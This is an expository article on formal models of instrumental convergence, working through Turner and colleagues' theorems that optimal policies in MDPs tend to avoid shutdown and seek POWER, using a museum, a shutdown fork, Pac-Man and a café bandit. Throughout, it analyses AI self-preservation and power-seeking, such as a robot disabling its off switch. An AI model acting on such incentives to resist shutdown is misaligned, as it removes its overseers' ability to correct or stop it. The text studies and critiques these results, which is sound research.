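# When formal models predict power-seeking: irreversible moves, long horizons and symmetry in Markov decision processes

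## The claim that most goals favour power, and the models used to test it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, serve almost any final goal. If it holds, one can predict something about a capable machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Researchers have put the claim into mathematics, mostly with the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The best-known results are a group of theorems from 2021, which show that in certain decision problems, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Those problems contain moves that the agent cannot undo, give weight to the distant future, and have a symmetry by which one set of options matches part of another. Small worked examples can show how much of the conclusion still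 holds when one of these features is missing.

### The informal claim and the charge of anthropomorphism

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a chess robot. A robot that is switched off plays no more games, so, as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains, any action that allows this to happen scores very low by the robot's own standard, and the robot will act strongly to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) later reduced the case for self-protection to a single conditional about chess.

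The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that certain instrumental values "increase the chances" that an agent will reach its goal, and that they do so for "a wide range of final goals" and in many kinds of situation. From this he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Power is not on the list, but later writers introduced it as the common element. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that an agent that is still running has at least some power to pursue its goals, and that resources, information and a better mind add to that power.

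Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that natural selection tied intelligence to survival in animals, but that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. In their view, intelligence is a means to goals that people supply. They pointed to orangutans, which are clever and largely solitary, and to female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

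This argument works against anyone who expects machines to want power for its own sake. It mostly does not apply to Omohundro, whose robot cares only about chess, or to Bostrom, who opened his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for the same reason: filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made the same reply in Scientific American in 2016. A robot sent for coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, and nobody has to program that incentive into it.

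But Russell's robot has one goal in one situation, and it is not obvious how widely the lesson applies. The robot has a reason to protect its off switch only while someone might press it and the coffee is undelivered. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose goal extends some way into the future, and he allowed that agents without easy ways of getting or using resources may not accumulate them. The remaining dispute is over how many goals and situations phrases like "a wide range of final goals and situations" cover, and more examples of single robots will not settle that.

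Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave an early mathematical version of this claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their agent acts in a universe of separate regions. They proved that every optimal strategy draws on a region the agent cares nothing about if that region can yield a net gain in resources and those resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere. They built the usefulness of resources into the model, and they concede that their agent stands outside its environment, so they can represent its death only crudely.

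In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to clarify the dispute between the two camps. Their model has no built-in resources and contains only states, moves between states, and a number for how good each state is. The theorems reached their published form in 2021.

### A museum visit as a decision process

A visitor with a single-entry ticket is standing in a museum lobby. The model has four *states*: lobby, gallery, café and street. The lobby has doors to the gallery and the street, and the café is behind the gallery. At each step, say every ten minutes, the visitor picks an *action*, either staying put or walking through a door. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. They are all certain in this example, but the model could also include a café door that sometimes jams.

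"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that still matters must be included in the state, so being on the street with an unused ticket and being there after the visit would be two different states. Here, "street" means the state after the visit, when the visitor can't get back in. Every action there leads back to the same state, so it is a *terminal state*, which modellers often use to represent shutdown.

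A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and stands for the agent's goal. Suppose this visitor rates the lobby 0, the gallery 1, the street 2 and the café 3. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, for example "from the lobby to the gallery, from the gallery to the café, then stay". To compare policies one adds up the rewards along the way, and the *discount rate* γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks each further step:

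$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \gamma^3 R(s_3) + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, leaving at once gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 2 and so on, which adds up to 18. Walking to the café and staying gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 3 and so on, which adds up to 25.2. An *optimal policy* is one that collects the largest such sum available, and for this visitor at this discount rate it leads to the café. With other discount rates the same ratings give other answers:

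| Discount rate γ | Leave for the street | Walk to the café and stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 25.2 |

The café gives more reward than the street, but it is one step further away, and the agent must first pass through a room that gives less reward than either. When the discount factor γ is below 0.5, the agent does better by going to the street.

Here, a discount rate γ near 1 means patience, and an agent with such a rate is called *farsighted*. In economics, a high discount rate usually means impatience, and Bostrom uses the term this way when he notes that a very high rate would discourage investment in technology. At γ = 1, the sum is infinite for any steady positive reward, so theorists study what happens as γ approaches 1. In that limit, the policy with the higher long-run average reward per step is better, and the rewards collected on the way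 matter only when those averages are equal.

The other convention is that the agent keeps receiving a terminal state's reward forever, and the definition doesn't require that reward to be low. If a visitor rates the street 4 and everything else as before, leaving is the best choice at every discount rate below 1. Similarly, shutdown is the best available outcome under some reward functions, and the theorems are about how common those functions are.

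These models restrict the goals an agent can have. As Tarsney points out, they assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, each assigned to a single time step. The goal of seeing every room exactly once depends on the whole route, so it fits only if the modeller includes the route so far in the state.

### What a contextual bandit leaves out

The cashier in the museum café suggests one cake to each customer. The customer is the *context*, the suggestion is the action, and the reward depends on whether the customer buys the cake. The suggestion doesn't affect who comes next in the queue, so this is a *contextual bandit* (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits").

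In an MDP, the probability of the next state depends on both the present state and the action. A bandit also has situations, actions and rewards, but the action doesn't affect which state comes next. *Immediate Reward*, a section of the 1996 survey of reinforcement learning by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues, explains that the problem then reduces to maximising immediate reward given the current state. Even a cashier with γ = 0.99 can treat each sale on its own, because later sales add the same amount to the total whatever the cashier suggests. For the same reason, no suggestion leaves the cashier with more power than another.

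Whether a real task is a bandit depends on how the world responds to the agent's choices, as well as on how we label the task. If bad suggestions drove customers away for good, the queue would depend on the cashier's earlier choices, and we would have to model the café as an MDP.

### Power, optimality and behaviour

"Agents tend to seek power" can mean at least three things, and people often shift between them. The museum distinguishes these meanings fairly well.

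Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a state's power, roughly, by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the four ratings are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the visitor is so farsighted that only the final resting place counts. The street offers only one place to be, with an average rating of 1/2. From the lobby the visitor can settle in the best of four places, and the highest of four such ratings averages 4/5, so leaving reduces the visitor's power by this measure.

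Whether the move is optimal for most goals is a separate question. Under the same assumptions, each of the four places is equally likely to be best, so leaving is optimal for one visitor in four and staying inside is optimal for the other three.

Here the two answers agree, partly because of the goals these visitors happen to have. Suppose instead that nine visitors in ten have a train to catch, so they rate the street 1 and everything else 0, while the tenth cares only about the café. The average is then 0.9 on the street and 1 in the lobby, so the lobby still has more power, yet leaving is optimal for nine visitors in ten. Any claim about "most goals" therefore needs a way of counting goals that does not assume the answer. Tarsney proposes imagining an agent with randomly generated goals and requiring that swapping the values of two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that no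 outcome is favoured from the start. The visitors in this example don't meet that requirement, because far more of them value the street than the café.

"Optimal" also differs from Bostrom's "increase the chances". A floor plan increases a visitor's chances of finding the café, but a visitor who can already see the café sign won't queue to buy a floor plan.

Whether a real system will take the move is a further question, because an optimal policy is the best possible rule for a given reward function, while a trained system follows whatever rule its training produced. Turner and colleagues leave the step from optimal to learned policies to future work. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's sentence contains a similar gap between the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals (Goal Realization) and the claim that a wide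 range of agents would pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

The example is a good objection to Bostrom's inference but a weaker one to a claim about optimality, because a reward function can include the scruples. If a function gives low enough reward to the states that follow a robbery, robbery is not optimal for it, and a count over goals will reflect that. The objection is strong again when someone uses the count to forecast real behaviour, because the share of all conceivable reward functions that favour a move is not an estimate of how often designers and training will produce an agent with such a function. Thorstad also points out that showing that agents tend to pursue power doesn't show how much power they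 would pursue. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and most people who want money or influence never come near that.

### Three conditions to vary

The farsighted visitor's reason to stay inside rests on three features of the set-up, and one can alter each of them separately.

Walking onto the street is an *option-closing move*, meaning that the visitor can never again reach some states that were reachable before. With a day pass instead of a single-entry ticket, the same step would be *reversible*. The visitor might lose some time but could still reach every state that was reachable before.

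The table varies farsightedness. In the example, the visitor leaves at γ = 0.2 but heads for the café at γ = 0.9, although the building and the visitor's tastes are the same.

The symmetry is between the street and the gallery. A visitor who takes the street door can only stay on the street, while one who takes the gallery door can stay in the gallery or go on to the café. For any visitor who does best by leaving, exchanging the ratings of the street and the gallery produces a visitor who does best by walking into the gallery. Some gallery-goers are left out of this pairing, because a farsighted visitor who likes the café best walks into the gallery both before and after the exchange. Turner and colleagues say that in such cases one set of options contains a copy of the other. If the street instead offered several distinct ways to spend the afternoon and the gallery led to a single room,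 this argument would give no reason to expect most visitors to stay.

Changing one condition at a time shows what each contributes. Turner and colleagues' running example, a fork with a shutdown state, has moves that close off options, symmetry and, when the agent is farsighted, a long horizon. A contextual bandit has no moves that close off options, because nothing the agent does changes what it can reach later.

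## A fork with a shutdown state: the 2021 theorems worked through

Turner and colleagues explain their theorems with a world of eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, after which it can never return. Left and right each lead through an entrance into a room with two spots. The table uses simple labels instead of the original's arrow symbols.

| From | The agent can move to |
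|---|---|
| start | ℓ₀ (left entrance), r₀ (right entrance) or ∅ (shutdown) |
| ℓ₀ | ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ |
| ℓ₁ | ℓ₁ (stay) or ℓ₂ |
| ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ |
| r₀ | r₁ or r₂ |
| r₁ | r₁ (stay) or r₂ |
| r₂ | r₂ (stay) or r₁ |
| ∅ | ∅ (stay) |

The rooms differ only in that the agent can stay at r₂ but not at ℓ₂. If r₂ has the most reward, the agent can stay there indefinitely, but if ℓ₂ does, the agent can be there at most every other step. All later differences between left and right come from this one.

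### Options as visit distributions

To compare the rooms without fixing a goal, one needs a description of what the agent can do in each. Turner and colleagues use the *visit distribution*, a discounted count of the time that a policy π, starting in state s, spends in each state:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step t and a 0 for every other state. The entries of a visit distribution always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. An agent at ℓ₁ can stay there, which puts all 10 units on ℓ₁, or alternate between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, which puts 5.26 on ℓ₁ and 4.74 on ℓ₂. An agent at ∅ can only put all 10 units on ∅. The value of a policy is the sum of each entry times the reward of its state. The goal is used only in this last calculation, so the set of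 available visit distributions, 𝓕(s), depends only on the world.

Eleven visit distributions are available from the start state: four through the left room, six through the right room, and shutdown. Turner and colleagues call an option *dominated* if it is not the single best choice for any reward function at any discount rate, and they write 𝓕ₙd(s) for the options that remain. Most of the eleven are dominated. Walking back and forth between r₁ and r₂, for example, is never strictly better than settling at one of the two. Two options remain on the right, settling at r₁ and settling at r₂. Two also remain on the left, settling at ℓ₁ and alternating between the spots beginning with ℓ₂.

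So the left and right each have two useful options, but the theorems use a different comparison. After a change of labels, the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and it can also settle at the second spot in the right room.

### POWER

POWER is the exact version of the average used in the museum example, taken over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions and with two corrections:

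$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get from s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front turns the sum into a weighted average per step, because the sum would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

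Suppose the rewards of the eight states are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent at ∅ receives the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2. From r₁ the agent moves to the better of two states and stays there, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

Starting from ℓ₁ and counting the next step as the first, the agent can be at the better of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ on every odd-numbered step, for an average reward of 2/3. On every even-numbered step it must be at ℓ₁, for an average of 1/2. Each even-numbered step has γ times the weight of the step before it, so the weighted average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

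| POWER at | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (shutdown) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| ℓ₁ (left room) | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| r₁ (right room) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The rooms have equal POWER for an agent that cares only about the next step, because the missing move at ℓ₂ makes no difference until the step after. The entrances ℓ₀ and r₀ have the same POWER as the rooms behind them, so the table also ranks the three first moves.

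An action "seeks POWER" only relative to another action, when it leads on average to a state with at least as much POWER as the other action does. In the fork, every first move lowers the agent's POWER. The same calculation gives about 0.81 for the start in the farsighted limit, and even going right, the most power-seeking first move, lowers it to 0.67.

These figures depend heavily on the distribution of goals. If the distribution contains only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state ∅ and 0 elsewhere, then ∅ has the maximum possible POWER.

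### "Most reward functions" as a vote

To avoid favouring some goals from the start, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and look at all its reshufflings, the versions that use the same numbers but assign them to different states. (They call this set the *orbit*.) Eight different numbers on eight states have 40,320 reshufflings. The authors describe the comparison as a vote. Each version for which right is optimal and left is not counts for right, each version for which the reverse holds counts for left, and versions that make both optimal or neither optimal do not count. For two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$, the notation $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that for every starting point 𝒟,

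$$\left|\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f_1(\mathcal D')>f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|\;\geq\;\left|\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f_1(\mathcal D')<f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|$$

𝒟 can be a single reward function or a distribution of them. A tie is enough to satisfy the definition of "most". For example, the goal of being in one particular state, with reward 1 there and 0 everywhere else, has eight versions, one for each state. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, three versions favour right, three favour left, one favours shutdown, and the version that rewards only the start makes all three moves equal. Right satisfies the definition against left because equal numbers of versions favour each.

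When rewards are IID, meaning each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The majority comparison across the orbit then reduces to a single inequality between probabilities or averages, which one can check by direct calculation.

The definition also counts every reshuffling once, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others to be the goal someone specifies.

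### The swap

The proof that right cannot lose the vote against left is an exact version of the exchange of ratings in the museum example. $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ is the best value an agent can get under reward function R if it goes left, and the notation for the other moves is similar.

1. Take any R for which left is optimal and right is not. Then $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ is greater than $V_{\text{right}}(R)$ and at least as great as $V_{\text{shutdown}}(R)$.
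2. Make a new reward function R′ by exchanging the rewards of ℓ₀ and r₀, of ℓ₁ and r₁, and of ℓ₂ and r₂. The start and ∅ keep theirs.
3. Every route through the left room has a mirror image on the right, and under R′ the mirror image collects exactly what the original collected under R. So $V_{\text{right}}(R')$ is at least $V_{\text{left}}(R)$.
4. By the same reasoning, any left route under R′ collects what its mirror image collected under R. So $V_{\text{left}}(R')$ is at most $V_{\text{right}}(R)$.
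5. Together these give

$$V_{\text{left}}(R')\;\leq\;V_{\text{right}}(R)\;<\;V_{\text{left}}(R)\;\leq\;V_{\text{right}}(R')$$

The exchange does not change the value of shutting down, which was at most $V_{\text{left}}(R)$, so right is optimal for R′ and left is not. Making the same exchange again restores R, so no two reward functions share a partner. Therefore, within any set of reshufflings, at least as many versions favour right as favour left. The same chain of inequalities, with averages in place of single values, proves the corresponding result for POWER.

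The argument does not work in the other direction, because settling at r₂ has no counterpart on the left. Suppose r₂ has reward 1, ℓ₂ has 0.9 and everything else has 0. At γ = 0.9, right is optimal both before and after the exchange. After it, r₂ has the smaller reward, but settling there is still better than being at ℓ₂ every other step. Because of reward functions like this one, right is optimal for more reward functions than left.

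### Two propositions that hold at every discount rate

Formally, one set of options contains a copy of another when some exchange of states in pairs, written φ, turns the second set into part of the first. Proposition 6.6 applies this to POWER. If a state's options contain a copy of the useful options at another state, the first state has at least as much POWER in most reshufflings:

$$\phi\cdot\mathcal F_{\text{nd}}(s')\subseteq\mathcal F(s)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\geq_{\text{most}}\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\quad\text{for all }\gamma\in[0,1]$$

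If s also has a useful option outside the copy, the reverse claim fails for γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the fork, this ranks r₁ above ℓ₁, and both above ∅. These comparisons are only pairwise. The reshufflings that put ∅ below ℓ₁ may differ from those that put ℓ₁ below r₁, so it doesn't follow that most goals agree on the whole ranking.

Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action a′, both taken in state s. Then, for every γ from 0 to 1:

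- a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′ in most reshufflings, provided that the agent cannot get back to s after taking a′;
- a is optimal at least as often as a′, $\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)\geq_{\text{most}}\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a',\gamma)$, provided that no other first move gives the agent access to the states behind a or a′.

As in Proposition 6.6, a useful option outside the copy rules out the reverse claims when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

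These two provisos introduce irreversibility. The options after a′ are those of policies that choose a′ whenever the agent is in s. If the agent could return to s, it could choose a the second time, so this list would omit much of what it could do after a′ and make a′ look weaker than it is. The second proviso keeps the value of the remaining move unchanged, as step 5 of the swap requires. If a third move also led into the right room, the swap would change that move's value too, and the partner of a reward function that favoured left might favour the third move over right.

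The fork satisfies both provisos, since nothing leads back to the start and each room has only one way in. Alex Turner gave an everyday example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. Before going shopping, a person can phone a friend to ask for a lift, or phone the same friend and end the friendship. The first call leaves open every option that the second does, plus the lift.

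The symmetry has to be exact, which Turner called "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". Even in this fork, Proposition 6.9 does not apply to the choice between going right and shutting down. The agent reaches ∅ in one step and stays there, whereas every route to the right passes through r₀ before reaching its destination, so no relabelling of the states can turn the shutdown route into one of the routes to the right.

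An example shows that this matters. A reward function that gives 1 to six of the eight states and 0 to the other two has 28 versions. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal and right is not in seven versions, and the reverse holds in six. In six of the seven versions where shutdown beats right, the right room is just as good as ∅ in the long run, and right is worse only because the reward at the entrance r₀ is 0.

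### Dropping the journey: Theorem 6.13

To get a result about shutdown, Turner and colleagues change the standard of optimality. An *average-optimal* policy maximises long-run reward per step, so rewards collected on the way don't count, even to break ties. Policies are compared only by their *recurrent state distribution*, or long-run outcome, which is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Six long-run outcomes are possible from the start of the fork. The agent can end up at ℓ₁, r₁, r₂ or ∅, or it can alternate for ever in either room. Alternating on the right is dominated, as before.

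Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes, D and D′, that are available from the same state. If D contains a copy of D′, and no state that occurs in D or D′ also occurs in any of the other useful outcomes, then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D,\text{average})\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D',\text{average})$$

In other words, most reshufflings make the best outcome at least as likely to lie in D as in D′. The reverse is false if D has a useful outcome outside its copy of D′. The condition of no shared states ensures that the exchange leaves the remaining outcomes unchanged, as the second proviso does in Proposition 6.9.

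The theorem is about where agents end up, and irreversibility makes it a result about their first move too. If the agent could still change rooms later, we could not infer which door it should take now from the fact that most goals are best served on the right. Turner and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and judge such forks "reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions". They warn that care is needed elsewhere, and an appendix describes a small world in which moving towards more POWER is a detour for most goals.

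In this section's fork, the three first moves lead to separate sets of outcomes, so the theorem applies to every pair. Exchanging ∅ with r₁ shows that the right room's outcomes contain a copy of shutdown, and exchanging ∅ with ℓ₁ shows the same for the left room. As before, the right room's outcomes also contain a copy of the left room's. In each comparison the larger set has a useful outcome left over, so the theorem ranks right above left and left above shutdown, again pair by pair. In the example with two zeros, the vote between right and shutdown changes from six against seven to seven against one once the entrances no longer count.

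Corollary 6.14 is the special case that gives the result about shutdown. Pick any place where the agent could stay for ever. If there is at least one other such place within reach, most reshufflings make it at least as likely that the best long-run outcome is something else:

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(\text{all other outcomes},\text{average})\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(\{\text{staying at }s_x\},\text{average})$$

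With a third place in reach, the reverse fails. This is a weak statement on its own, and it holds for r₂ as much as for ∅. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room tends not to end up idling at that exact spot, but it may well cross it. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so if it tends not to end up there, it must also tend not to enter it.

### Checking the fork with actual shares

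IID rewards turn these rankings into ordinary probabilities, so one can work out the shares. With uniform rewards in the farsighted limit, the best the left room offers is the larger of R(ℓ₁) and the average of R(ℓ₁) and R(ℓ₂). The probability F(x) that this is at most x equals 3x²/2 for x up to 1/2, and 2x − x²/2 − 1/2 above that. Shutdown is best when its reward beats the left room's best and both spots on the right:

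$$\mathbb P(\text{shutdown})=\int_0^1 x^2F(x)\,dx=\frac{113}{480}\approx 23.5\%$$

Like ∅, r₁ and r₂ each offer one place to stay, so they each have the same share as ∅. The left room has the rest.

| Best long-run outcome | First move | Share of reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at r₁ | right | 23.5% |
| Stay at r₂ | right | 23.5% |
| Stay at ℓ₁ | left | 20.0% |
| Alternate between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | left | 9.4% |
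| Stay at ∅ | shutdown | 23.5% |

Right is optimal for 113/240 of reward functions (about 47%), left for 47/160 (about 29%), and shutdown for about 24%. This order matches the theorem. For an agent with γ close to 0, the shares are one third each, because its choice depends only on the reward of the next state and the three next states are alike.

More than three quarters of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but almost a quarter favour it, which is a lot for a result that people often summarise as "most goals favour survival". These shares depend on how many places the agent can stay in for ever. If there are k such places, including shutdown, and the reward function has no ties, each place has the highest reward among them in exactly 1/k of the reshufflings. Shutdown can therefore be average-optimal in at most 1/k of them. In the fork, k is 4, so the limit is 25%. With a thousand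 places, it would be 0.1%.

### Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues' larger example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. They keep the rules of movement but discard the score, so any reward function over the game's states can be the goal. In the position they consider, moving left means immediate death by ghost, and the game then enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. Any other direction leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. By Corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though hardly any of the possible goals resemble playing Pac-Man well.

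On AXRP, Turner described swapping rewards in this case. He started with a goal that gives its highest reward to the screen after death by this ghost, then swapped that reward with the one for a screen after death on level 53. The new goal requires the player to survive until level 53.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked what happens if the final screen shows only the words "game over". Every death then leads to the same state, and Turner agreed that average-optimal policies need not prefer staying alive. If every game must also end eventually, all policies have the same long-run average reward, so that average doesn't distinguish between dying now and dying on level 53. Filan objected that average-optimal agents are therefore a poor model of how a smart agent would behave. Turner accepted the point and suggested considering agents that discount the future slightly instead.

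A detail of the final screen can decide the result, which is uncomfortable. The modeller chooses whether "dead" is one state or thousands, and the same goes for "switched off". The corollary is not in doubt, but anyone who applies it to a real machine first has to justify how they divide the world into states.

### Sufficient conditions

All these results derive the tendency from symmetry. Turner and colleagues claim in their abstract only that certain symmetries are "sufficient", and the theorems do not rule out the tendency where the symmetry is missing. For example, Proposition 6.9 does not apply to the comparison between right and shutdown, yet with uniform IID rewards the best route to the right is worth more than shutdown with probability (3 + γ)/6, which is above one half at every positive discount rate. The symmetry guarantees the result for every set of reshufflings, and without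 it a particular set can give the opposite result, as the one with two zeros did.

Real environments will rarely have exact symmetries, and Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes the condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet. Turner said on AXRP that he suspected changing one transition probability by, say, 0.0001 would weaken the conclusion only slightly. That seems plausible, but the 2021 paper has no theorem about near-symmetry and leaves the question to future work.

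It also leaves open how strong the tendency is. The definition of "most" guarantees only that at least as many of a goal's reshufflings favor power-seeking as oppose it. The authors ask whether the incentive is stronger in a world where a million different exchanges work than in a world where only one does. Turner said on AXRP that he had since found bounds showing that the vast majority of a goal's reshufflings carry these incentives.

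The 2021 theorems also leave a gap for agents that are very patient but still discount. POWER changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists at discount rates close enough to 1. For the share of goals that make an action optimal, the paper leaves the link between average reward and γ ≈ 1 to future work. Turner (2022), a thesis that includes these theorems, sums them up by saying that "most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation", but the supporting corollary in the 2021 paper is about agents that maximise average reward.

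## A single choice with no later consequences: the contextual bandit

In the fork, each first move leaves a patient agent with a different amount of POWER. The cashier in the museum café, who can suggest a lemon, carrot or chocolate cake, faces a contextual bandit, where no suggestion gives more POWER than the others.

That still needs a proof, because POWER is a property of states and a bandit doesn't specify a state that follows an action. Calculating POWER requires adding such states, and there is more than one way to do it. The cashier could go on serving customers, each suggestion could lead to its own ending, or all suggestions could lead to the same ending. No suggestion leads to more POWER than another in any of these models, although the one with separate endings requires an assumption about goals that the other two don't.

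### The queue moves on

Suppose the cashier goes on serving. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so the model has a state x for each customer who might be waiting, and a state (x, a) for having just suggested cake a to customer x. The reward for the suggestion, R(x, a), arrives in (x, a), where there is nothing left to decide. The next customer then steps up, and it is customer x′ with probability μ(x′), whatever the cashier suggested. The optimal value after a suggestion is therefore

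$$V^*_R\big((x,a),\gamma\big)=R(x,a)+\gamma W_R,\qquad W_R=\sum_{x'}\mu(x')\,V^*_R(x',\gamma)$$

Here $W_R$ is the average value of facing the next customer, and neither x nor a appears in it. The definition of POWER subtracts the present reward, which leaves

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}\big((x,a),\gamma\big)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[\gamma W_R\right]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[W_R\right]$$

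For every reward function, $\gamma W_R$ is the same after each suggestion, so the suggestions are tied before any averaging over goals. The distribution of goals therefore makes no difference, whether it is IID, leans heavily towards lemon cake, or contains only one goal.

With uniform IID rewards, a state with a waiting customer has an average reward of 1/2, and the best of three suggestions has an average reward of 3/4. The two kinds of state alternate, so at γ = 0.9 POWER after any suggestion is (1/2 + 0.9 × 3/4)/1.9, or about 0.618. While a customer is waiting, POWER is slightly higher, about 0.632, because the next choice is one step closer. The cashier's POWER alternates between these two values all day, whatever the cashier suggests.

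A 2020 draft of Turner and colleagues' paper has a more general version of this result, for IID rewards in worlds without chance. By Corollary 7 of the draft, two states with the same successors have equal POWER. This is because the optimal value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the best value available one step later, and POWER leaves out the state's own reward, so it depends only on where the state leads. The queue involves chance, so the corollary as stated covers only a café with one kind of customer, but the same calculation works with chance and without IID rewards.

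The proof assumes only that the cashier has no influence on the queue, so customers don't have to arrive independently of each other either. Families may come before noon and pensioners afterwards, or a whole coach party may follow the first tourist. W then depends on x, because the current customer helps predict the next one. It still doesn't depend on a, so every cake the cashier could suggest to a given customer leaves the same POWER.

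### Actions that end the process

A bandit can also be a one-off choice. Suppose there is a single customer, and each suggestion a leads to its own terminal state $t_a$, where the agent receives the same reward for ever. The optimal value there is $R(t_a)/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(t_a,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[\frac{R(t_a)}{1-\gamma}-R(t_a)\right]=\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[R(t_a)\right]$$

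at every discount rate. Corollary 7 is no help here, because each ending has only itself as a successor. But IID rewards give all the endings the same expected reward, and therefore the same POWER.

For other distributions, we can return to the vote over reshufflings. Exchanging the rewards of the lemon and carrot endings turns every version in which lemon has more POWER into one in which carrot has more, and the same exchange turns it back, so the two groups are the same size. In the fork, the right room's extra option decided the vote, but neither cake has an extra option. This tie is weaker than the equality in the queue because it holds only for the count over all reshufflings. In any one reshuffling, one ending will usually have more POWER than the other.

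Now suppose the café closes after the suggestion, whichever cake it was. The model again needs a separate state for each suggestion, because rewards are attached to states and couldn't depend on the cake if every suggestion led straight to the closed café. Each of these states leads only to the closed café, whose reward the agent then receives at every step. POWER after any suggestion therefore equals the average of that reward. As in the queue, this equality holds for every distribution of goals.

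### A belief that one cake pays more

Suppose a manager is certain that, for every customer, lemon cake has a reward of 0.8, carrot 0.5 and chocolate 0.2. The manager has no view about the other states, whose rewards average 0.5. The table compares this belief with uniform IID rewards at γ = 0.9.

| POWER after the suggestion, if | Uniform IID: any cake | Manager's belief: lemon | Carrot | Chocolate |
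|---|---|---|---|---|
| the queue moves on | 0.618 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| each cake has its own ending | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| the café closes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

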